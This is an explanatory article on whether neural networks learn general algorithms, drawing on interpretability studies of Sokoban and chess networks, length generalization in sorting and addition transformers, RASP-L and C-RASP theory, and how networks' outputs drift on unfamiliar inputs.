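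Small networks learn modular multiplication too, but earlier analyses found a dense mixture of frequencies and suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent complexity came from the analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers looked for frequencies in the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, they found a sparse set and much the same clock as before, a regularity that the earlier analyses had missed.

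For part of training, a network can also contain a general algorithm and still get unseen sums wrong. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: the network memorizes the training pairs, then builds the rotation circuit, then removes the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorized answers heavily hampers the general algorithm until the last phase.

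### How a Sokoban network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The same rules apply however large the board is, so a good planning procedure could work at any size.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a planner or a model of the rules. It is recurrent, meaning it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each layer's state has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board.

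Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels the 10th to the 50th. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier push is done.

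The network builds these plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels start short path segments next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Others extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. The kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than the ones that turn, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Where two directions are possible on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the path follows the stronger one.

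Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the channels. The extension kernels pass these along a path as they pass positive ones, so a dead end erases the path that led to it. In one 20-by-20 level, the path growing backwards from the target went straight up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back and weakened that route until the other route from the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned a push through the wall.

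This network's architecture guarantees that a rule learned for one square applies to every square. Its rules are therefore much closer to a general algorithm than the Othello network's, which don't carry over to other parts of the board.

Two experiments tested whether the plan drives the agent's moves. In the first, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Group size explains only part of the difference, since doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

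In the second experiment, they edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take, and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| Edited channels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

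The scores near 100% are unsurprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The 86.3% for box paths is better evidence that the plan matters. Agent paths matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. Four more networks trained with different seeds also had path channels and extension kernels, so this design isn't specific to one training run.

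Their account leaves 21 channels unlabelled and doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle slightly can also change which plan the agent picks, for no reason the researchers could identify. Someone who knows the planning procedure can therefore predict that the agent will follow a connected path from box to target, but not always which path.

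### Boards larger than any in training

The network as trained can't play on a larger board. Its last stage, which turns the channels into a move, takes exactly 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers. A 20-by-20 board produces 12,800, and the network has no weights for the extra ones. The kernels don't have this limit, because they slide over a grid of any size. Like the table of 113 numbers in the modular addition network, the final stage can't accept larger inputs, even though the procedure could extend to them.

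Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced this stage, which had about 800,000 weights, with a much smaller readout. It uses a probe to predict the next move from each square separately, and then pools the predictions over the board. On familiar medium-difficulty levels, the replacement agreed with the original stage 77.9% of the time. They then tried the modified network on a public collection of human-made puzzles:

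| Levels | Readout | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| New levels from the training source | original | 99.3% |
| Medium-difficulty levels | original | 76.6% |
| Human-made, within 10 by 10 | replacement | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Human-made, larger in one dimension | replacement | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Human-made, larger in both | replacement | 64 of 484 (13%) |

These numbers are hard to interpret because level difficulty, the readout and board size all change at once. The human-made levels are often more difficult, and the replacement readout makes its own mistakes, so the solve rate is down to 45% even before the boards get larger. Difficulty seems to matter a lot, since the network solved 74% of the larger levels in one easy set but none of the 48 larger levels in another. It still solved some levels with more than four boxes, and the largest boards it solved (18 by 21 and 14 by 27) had nearly four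 times the area of a training board. The 2025 paper more cautiously describes the network's reach as boards two to three times the training area.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another agent with the same design and found similar flexibility in its plans. They used probes to read the agent's plans on levels with extra boxes and targets, levels where walls appeared or vanished partway through, and even levels with no agent on the board. The agent formed sensible plans in all of their examples. These were hand-made illustrations, so they show that the procedure can handle such changes but don't measure how reliably it does.

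More time to compute sometimes helps. Each use of a kernel extends a plan by only one square, so a long plan takes time to develop. The trained agent often walks in circles at the start of a level while this happens. Letting it wait for six steps before its first move raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and it needed 128 such steps to solve one larger level. But it solved another level with up to 16 extra steps and failed with 32 or more.

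### Why long plans fade

The network's clearest limit appeared on levels that are easy for a person. In a zig-zag level, the agent pushes boxes through a series of long lanes, with few real choices. The network solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it waited before moving. So neither a lack of time nor the difficulty of the puzzle can be the main explanation.

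The 2025 paper traces the cause to the path channels, where the signal weakens as a path gets longer. On a 40-by-40 board, the plan stopped extending after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the kernels strong enough for a 10-by-10 board, and nothing in training required them to be stronger.

This can sharply limit a procedure. In a hypothetical case where each extra square preserved 90% of the signal, 35% would be left after 10 squares and only 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the signal would grow with distance.

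The researchers tried this on the real network by scaling up the weights that extend and maintain the plan. Without scaling, the network solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. With scaling, it solved the 40-by-40 version. The paper is inconsistent about the factor. In the main text, the network solves a 40-by-40 level at 1.4, but in an appendix it solves the board at 1.2 and gets stuck in a loop at 1.4. At 1.2, the limit for zig-zag levels rose from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25, and the plans faded again on larger levels. At larger factors, the network got stuck on wrong paths and couldn't backtrack, and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

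This is strong evidence that the procedure was general in design. The researchers changed only one multiplier, without retraining, and the same kernels could then plan across a board with 16 times the training area. It's also strong evidence that knowing the design isn't enough to predict where the network stops working. The procedure "extend paths from both ends and prune the dead ends" doesn't imply a failure at 16 by 16. To predict that, an observer would have to measure how quickly the signal fades or test longer paths. Sorting and other tasks with inputs of varying length raise the same problem.

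A description of the algorithm can also be slightly wrong and still fit the network's behaviour on familiar inputs. The Sokoban network usually takes the shortest route, but it doesn't choose by comparing lengths. It takes the path that connects first and with the strongest signal, which is normally the short one because it takes fewer steps to build. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by planting two partial paths in the network's state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each had two squares left to go, the network took the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter.

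### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero contains a general procedure that has a large effect in some positions and a smaller one in others. The program normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Without the search, the network chooses a move from the current position in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network alone considers future moves or just recognizes promising patterns.

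"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version of it doesn't, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. The experiment replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on the square where the third move (the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply) lands had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move, equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

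Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Even in these puzzles, they found weaker effects when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. They also didn't establish how look-ahead combines with simpler heuristics in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead mechanism varies a lot with the type of position. One attention unit that carries information from the third move back to the first was important when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move, but mattered less in other patterns. It also mattered more when checkmate was near. The same unit seemed to respond to the same patterns later in a sequence, at the fifth and seventh moves, although the signal from the seventh was weak.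 So the look-ahead generalizes across how far ahead a pattern occurs, but is specialized to certain patterns. Cruz couldn't determine whether to call it true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations of Leela's intermediate layers directly into its output stage to see which move each layer's activations would produce. Using selection criteria like those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The usual signs of look-ahead also appeared on these "forgotten" puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker.

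The likely cause is that the last layers favor safe play. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions but lost 129. Removing the last layer isn't a good fix either, since that layer added about 600 Elo points in the researchers' own tournament.

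To check whether Leela had been trained to play the wrong moves, Sandmann and colleagues also ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates its training targets. The search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. These positions most likely never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in familiar games to positions where it doesn't. An observer who knew only about the look-ahead would expect Leela to find a forced checkmate in two moves, but in many of these puzzles it doesn't. If they also knew about the preference for safety, they could better predict that Leela is most likely to go wrong when winning requires a sacrifice.

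## What happens when networks trained on short inputs are given long ones?

Researchers often check whether a network has learned a general algorithm by training it on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. Answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training is called length generalization. Tasks such as sorting and addition suit this test because the correct rule is known and is the same at every length, and a short program can grade every answer. The longer inputs are also certain to fall outside the training distribution, and researchers can choose exactly how much longer to make them.

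The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because other things change with it. A transformer has to represent positions it never used in training, so it may fail only because those positions are new. Researchers can reduce this problem by shifting short training examples to random positions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that this helped a lot but didn't make networks perfect on longer inputs. The contents of the input can change too. For example, the numbers in a longer list drawn from the same range are closer together, which matters a great deal in sorting.

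### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, typically between 1 and 256, from smallest to largest. The researchers left out all position information, so unfamiliar positions couldn't cause a failure. All the networks had the same training data and differed only in their starting weights. They reached 100% accuracy early in training.

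The researchers then disabled the second attention layer in each trained network. Some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted every list. The rest, which they call two-stage, sorted almost none. With the layer intact, both kinds sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but on longer lists, up to the maximum of 256, the two-stage networks stay almost perfect while the single-stage networks fail.

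Suppose a network is sorting 58, 12, 31 and 14, and has just written 14. The next number should be 31, the smallest one above 14. Attention gathers information from the list as a weighted average. In a single-stage network, most of the weight usually goes to 31, but some goes to larger numbers such as 58. The result blends several candidates, and the researchers think that neurons later in the network select the right one. At the training length, about 3.6 entries each receive more than 4% of the weight. On lists eight times as long, 8.7 do, so there are more candidates to tell apart.

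The first layer of a two-stage network gathers fewer candidates, about 1.5 at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length. The two layers also divide the work according to the gap, the difference between the current number and the next one. With the second attention layer disabled, most two-stage networks could no longer sort random lists, but they still found the next number whenever the gap was 1. The second layer handles larger gaps. When the researchers forced each layer in turn to put its weight on a number they chose, the first layer had almost no direct control over the output once the gap reached 20.

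At medium gaps, the first layer's choice seems to act as an upper limit for the second layer, which then searches only a narrow range. When the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer onto a larger number, the second layer usually put most of its weight between the two. At typical gaps, the second layer puts most of its weight on the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

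### A flaw that random tests would never find

Single-stage networks also fail on some lists of the length they trained on. They can't sort scrambled consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, while two-stage networks can.

Random testing would not reveal this. There are $N-K+1$ runs of $K$ consecutive integers between 1 and $N$, one for each possible starting number, so the chance that a random list is a run is

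$$\frac{N-K+1}{\binom{N}{K}}.$$

For $K = 16$ and $N = 256$, this is 241 divided by about $10^{25}$, or $2.4 \times 10^{-23}$. Training used 60,000 batches of 4,096 lists, or about 246 million lists, so the expected number of runs among them was about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Testing a million random lists per second would take 1.3 billion years, on average, to produce the first run, although a tester who suspected a problem with crowded lists could find it in one attempt.

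On average, a fraction $K/N$ of the gaps in a random list are equal to 1, so a list of 16 numbers has about one pair of neighbours. But the training data lacks lists with many small gaps together.

| Length of list ($N = 256$) | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Chance that the whole list is a run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 1 in 690,880 |
| 16 | 6.3% | $2.4 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| 32 | 12.5% | $3.9 \times 10^{-39}$ |
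| 128 | 50% | $2.2 \times 10^{-74}$ |
| 256 | 100% | 1 |

The table suggests that the failures on runs and on long lists are the same failure. Small gaps become more common as lists get longer, and a list of 256 numbers has only small gaps.

Training on longer lists fixes this flaw but makes the networks worse at handling large gaps. Single-stage networks trained on lists of length 32 got 89% of the steps in a full run right, although Gatmiry and colleagues put the chance of such a list at $10^{-39}$. Those trained on length 64 got every step right. But all the networks, including the two-stage ones, failed abruptly when a gap was too large, and the largest gap they could cross shrank as the training lists got longer. The two-stage solution copes with any amount of crowding, but it isn't a fully general way to sort, because it can still fail on a short list with one very large gap.

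Small differences in the starting weights determine which solution a network learns. In a version with numbers up to 128, 26% of networks became two-stage when both layers started at the same scale. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's starting weights 20% larger reduced it to zero.

The number of stages doesn't by itself determine whether a network sorts long lists correctly. These networks had one attention head (an independent attention unit) per layer. When the researchers gave each layer two heads, every network they trained at one standard width was single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists correctly. An auditor who had concluded from the first experiment that single-stage networks fail would have been wrong about them all.

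### When the simpler solution goes further

Gatmiry and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers, this time between 1 and 4,096 with repeats allowed. Some networks again used the second attention layer and some didn't, but the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

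The single-stage networks had a different weakness, repeated numbers. The researchers suggest a reason. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so if the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

A hundred copies therefore require a lead of 4.6. A second layer may help a network make such fine distinctions, but in these tests the benefit was smaller than the harm from crowding.

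In a third task, the network received a set of coin values and a target, and had to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fitted, writing each remainder. With coins of 1, 7, 10 and 25 and a target of 44, the correct output is 19, 9, 2, 1 and 0. Networks trained on sets of eight coins varied continuously in how much they relied on the second layer. Those that relied on it more tended to do better on larger sets, but the link was weaker than in sorting.

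A mechanism's simplicity isn't enough to predict how well it will work on longer inputs. In these experiments, knowing which inputs each mechanism gets wrong, and whether those inputs become more common with length, was more useful. The researchers worked this out after seeing the failures, and they leave open whether larger models trained on ordinary text split in the same way.

### Equal scores, unequal reach

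Starting weights also matter when networks learn to add. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million weights on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. To make the task easier, they had the networks read and write numbers from the units digit upwards, so each step needed only two digits and the previous carry. They also gave each digit a label marking its column, so the networks could tell which digits belonged together. The best network got over 98% of 100-digit sums right.

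Ten networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect on familiar lengths. On 100-digit sums, some were almost perfect and two got nearly everything wrong. Changing only the order of the training data also greatly changed accuracy on long sums, although some starting weights did well with any order. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell even within a single training run. D'Amour and colleagues call training like this underspecified, because it can produce networks that do equally well on familiar kinds of input but differ on unfamiliar ones.

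Larger networks didn't solve the problem. One with 5 million weights got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million. Standard methods for preventing overfitting helped only slightly. Longer training examples helped much more, but not in a way that would have been easy to forecast:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the best networks could do |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
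| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

The ratio goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.5, so someone who had seen only the first three rows might have guessed about 70 digits for the fourth.

The successful networks' errors were also hard to predict. Over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, but errors were about as common with a carry as without one, and on average they were spread evenly across the number. By contrast, an observer who knew the one-column lookahead rule for addition could tell which sums were risky.

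### Which tasks carry over

Researchers have had more success predicting which tasks will generalize to longer inputs than which training runs will. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a test based on a programming language called RASP. Each line of a RASP program describes something that a transformer layer can do at all positions at once. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, keeps only operations that they expect transformers to learn easily. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't calculate the middle position of the input.

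Their RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer, with one set of weights, can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes that solution.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it while going wrong elsewhere.

Sorting is a favourable case because it takes only one line of RASP-L. Networks trained on lists with a maximum length of at least 35 numbers did well on lists of 50. Parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is an unfavourable case. The natural method is to switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, but this takes more sequential steps as the string gets longer. The alternative is to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, but then the network has to represent ever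 larger totals exactly. The networks did no better than chance on strings just five symbols longer than those in training.

Whether a network can copy inputs longer than those it was trained on depends on the symbols. If every symbol in the input is different, the network can find the symbol it just wrote in the input and write the one that follows. Networks trained on up to 40 such symbols could copy 50. If the input contains only two different symbols, this rule is ambiguous, so the network has to keep track of exact positions, and it fails on longer inputs.

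The third condition explains some otherwise puzzling results. Networks learned to count from one number to another at lengths well beyond training, but not if all the training examples were the same length. Addition gives a more worrying example. With column labels, networks that wrote sums from left to right did well on longer random sums, but failed completely on sums such as 381 + 619, where a carry travels through every column. This requires the units column to add up to at least 10 and every other column to add up to exactly 9, which has a chance of about $0.45 \times 0.1^{49}$, or 5 in $10^{50}$, in a random 50-digit sum. As with runs of consecutive integers, random tests would have missed the flaw. Once the researchers included carries of every length in the training data, the networks also passed the harder test.

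RASP-L can also predict behaviour in cases that don't involve length. In one experiment, a network was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1s, using examples in which the last five were always 1. A rival theory, which measures simplicity by the degree of a polynomial, predicts that the network will ignore those five bits. In RASP-L, it's simpler to search the whole input for a 0 than to leave some positions out, so the prediction is that the network will check them too. The network was 100% accurate even when the only 0 was among the last five bits.

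The conjecture is about a network's behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the network's internals resemble the program. There is probably no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a set of data, so the conjecture can't be used to work out in advance how varied the data must be. It also doesn't predict how far a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights would probably start by mixing many computations chaotically. Even when a task has a short program, a particular training run can fail. Sorting has a one-line program, but many of Gatmiry's networks failed to sort longer lists.

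*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned the idea into a theorem, using a related language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols so far meet some condition and compares sums of these counts with constants. For example, it can check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep:

$$0 \le \#\text{open} - \#\text{close} \le 4 \text{ at every position}, \qquad \#\text{open} = \#\text{close} \text{ at the end.}$$

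This works at any length. Parity is again an exception, because comparing counts with fixed constants is not enough to tell whether an arbitrarily large count is odd.

The theorem assumes an idealized learner that always picks a simple transformer that fits every example up to some length. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, this learner will generalize to longer inputs once the training examples are long enough. Real training has no such guarantee, but the theory's predictions have matched experiments well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers could in principle do every task in an earlier set of experiments, but that their success on longer inputs varied as C-RASP predicted. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of.

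### How long is long enough?

A developer who wants a guarantee needs to know how long the training inputs must be. There is a computable bound on this length if some procedure, which always finishes, can take the maximum complexity of the correct rule and return a length $N$ such that a learner that has seen every example up to $N$ is certain to be right on all longer ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) asked which kinds of rules have such a bound.

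Finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a string, have a computable bound $N$ on how long the training strings must be to identify the rule. For an automaton with at most $c$ states, $N = 2c - 2$. Parity needs two states ("even" and "odd"), so $N$ is 2. A learner that knows it is looking for a two-state automaton can therefore identify parity from the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2, even though transformers fail to learn it from far more data. Context-free grammars, a richer class of rules, have no computable bound.

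Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that C-RASP has no computable bound either, even with only two layers. In their proof, they show that for any equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, they can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string exactly when the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. For x + y = z, the program checks that the string has as many z's as x's and y's combined. For x × y = z, it checks that the z's come in groups, one for each y, with as many z's in each group as there are x's in the string.

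No computable bound can exist, because it would give us an algorithm for deciding whether any equation of this kind has a solution, and mathematicians already knew that no such algorithm exists. You could calculate $N$, run the program on every string up to that length, and see if it accepts any. If it accepted none, it would have to be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution.

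Networks can still generalize to longer inputs. For each rule, some finite training length is enough for the idealized learner. But no general method can compute that length, so a developer could reach it without being able to know that they had. Reading the program doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it ever accepts any input. An auditor could understand every line of such a program and still be unable to rule out that it accepts some enormous input. Many individual programs are easy to check, though, including the one for brackets.

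The result applies to transformers whose attention becomes more precise as inputs get longer. Real computers have fixed precision. For fixed-precision transformers there is a computable bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, the number in the rule "accept if the string contains at least $2^{30}$ a's" takes only about 30 bits to write down, but on every string shorter than 1,073,741,824 symbols, the rule gives the same answers as one that rejects everything.

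These are worst cases, and there's no evidence that ordinary training produces rules like this one. Chen and colleagues found much better bounds for narrower classes. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the required length grows only with the square of the size of the constants. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form, where a billion a's in a row take up little space. Someone who needs a guarantee would do better to restrict the kind of rule the network can learn, because testing at greater lengths can't provide one in general.

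### More steps for longer inputs

Many procedures need more steps for longer inputs, and a looped transformer can provide them by applying the same layers more times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) used more passes for longer problems and got better results than the baseline methods on long inputs in tasks such as parity and addition.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how two looped designs handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, and why they eventually fail. In one task, the network starts from an entity and follows a chain of relations, such as from an author to her publisher to the publisher's home city. Training inputs had up to 12 tokens (a starting entity and 11 relations), and the networks received feedback only on the final answer. One design keeps the current entity at a fixed position and updates it on each pass,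 while its attention moves along the chain. The other passes the entity from each position to the next.

On inputs of 15 tokens, the fixed-position network still had the right entity at every step. On inputs of 30 tokens, it got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. The researchers then replaced its stored entity with the one from a run on the first 20 tokens of the same chain, and accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. So the network could still apply the rule, but its stored information had degraded, much as the Sokoban network's plans faded on large boards. The networks also rarely recovered from a mistake. If the chance of an error at each step is $h$ and errors are never repaired, the chance of getting $K$ steps right is

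$$(1-h)^K.$$

If a network has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has an 89% chance of completing 12 steps without error and a 37% chance of completing 100. If the error rate rises as the stored signals weaken, accuracy falls even faster.

Even a correct answer on a long input doesn't prove that the network followed the intended steps. In another of their tasks, each step multiplies the running value by a given number, adds 1 and takes the remainder:

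$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod M.$$

Suppose $M$ is 50 and the next multiplier is 10. Running values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the network can get the right answer without distinguishing between them. Such shortcuts aren't available if $M$ is prime and no multiplier is a multiple of it. The fixed-position design generalized to longer inputs for all five composite values of $M$ tested, but for only one of the three primes. With $M = 50$, it gave correct answers on long inputs even though the researchers could find only weak traces of the earlier running values. Passing a length test is therefore weaker evidence of a general algorithm when the task lets the network discard information.

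A more radical approach builds the repetition into the whole architecture. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network that applies one local rule at every position until nothing changes, and snaps its values to discrete symbols so that small errors can't build up. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. An observer can predict what input lengths this network will handle largely from its design, but the design suits only tasks that a local rule can solve.

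Transformers can also get more steps by writing out their intermediate work, since each new token is another pass through the network. In the RASP-L experiments, networks could learn to compute parity when they wrote down the running parity after each 1, with labels to keep their place. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols had perfect accuracy on strings of 50. But when networks had to find the most common symbol in a list, a layout that looks natural to a person lowered their accuracy, because producing it required a more complicated program than solving the task directly.

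Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs, even though it lets the transformer carry out any computation in principle. With a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, the theory guarantees this generalization only for problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve at any size. Transformers that don't write out steps are already limited to that class. The main obstacles are copying long stretches of text and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times.

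Their solution gives each place in memory its own marker token, so the supply of tokens has to grow with the problem. The network also records changes instead of values. If a variable goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, the record contains two changes into 1 and one change out of it, so the current value must be 1. The network can work this out by counting, without finding the most recent entry. With this format, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any computer program at any length. In experiments, this kind of formatting improved results on long problems, both for small transformers trained from scratch and for existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

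## Are failures on unfamiliar inputs patterned or erratic?

Researchers could explain where the Sokoban and sorting networks fail because they had worked out roughly how those networks compute their answers. Nobody has worked this out for most networks, so an observer has to look for patterns in the outputs. A failure is patterned if something the observer can check beforehand, such as how blurred a photo is, indicates whether the network will fail or what it will output. It is erratic if similar inputs get unrelated outputs and nothing visible distinguishes the inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

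### Drifting towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs tended to move towards a single constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input. The pattern is more orderly than the usual view in machine learning suggests, which is that networks behave erratically on off-distribution inputs and are often confidently wrong.

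For training answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a training penalty $\mathcal{L}$, the best constant guess is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

A standard image classifier outputs a probability for each class, so its best constant guess is each class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, that's 10% each. For a network that estimates a number and is trained to minimize squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the training answers.

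Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets with three kinds of penalty for errors. In one test, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches. In another, they trained on product photos of furniture and tested on clip art and paintings. Other tests used blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the best constant guess.

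Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations by its weights and adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of activations, the ones that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input puts more of its signal into other combinations, which the weights respond to only weakly, so the signal shrinks. If each of ten layers passed on only 70% as much signal as it does for a familiar input, the final signal would be about 3% as strong. The output then depends mostly on the biases, and in the networks studied, the biases alone produced an output very close to the best constant guess.

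Some of the networks also output an estimate of uncertainty, and those estimates rose on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs get smaller on such inputs.

A developer can use this drift to make a network cautious. In one experiment, a network received 1 point for naming the right class of an image, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of

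$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so abstaining is the best constant choice. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, although the two did about equally well on familiar images.

This is good evidence that confidence often falls predictably, but the answers may still be erratic. When a classifier's probabilities are all close to 10%, small remnants of the signal determine which class ranks highest. The results are also averages over whole test sets, which can hide some confident mistakes. The review data is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network got wrong, and it was probably less sure about those.

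### When the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first was adversarial images of handwritten digits, whose pixels an algorithm had altered to make the network fail. On these images, the network's internal signals grew instead of shrinking, and its outputs moved further from the constant.

The second exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photos. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but adding impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) raised them. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, one heuristic explains both results, because blur removes uneven texture and noise adds it. An ensemble's output would then drift to a default when its rules stop firing, but move elsewhere when irrelevant features trigger them. The same two outcomes were possible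 for Network B on four-digit sums.

Later work found similar drift in other systems. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finetuned language models on questions that included unfamiliar ones. Models trained on the correct answers to all of these questions gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar, while models trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones said it more often instead. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar result for models that make predictions from tables of data. Far enough from the training data, every query gets the same prediction, though the paper presents this as the limit of a trend, not as an experimental result.

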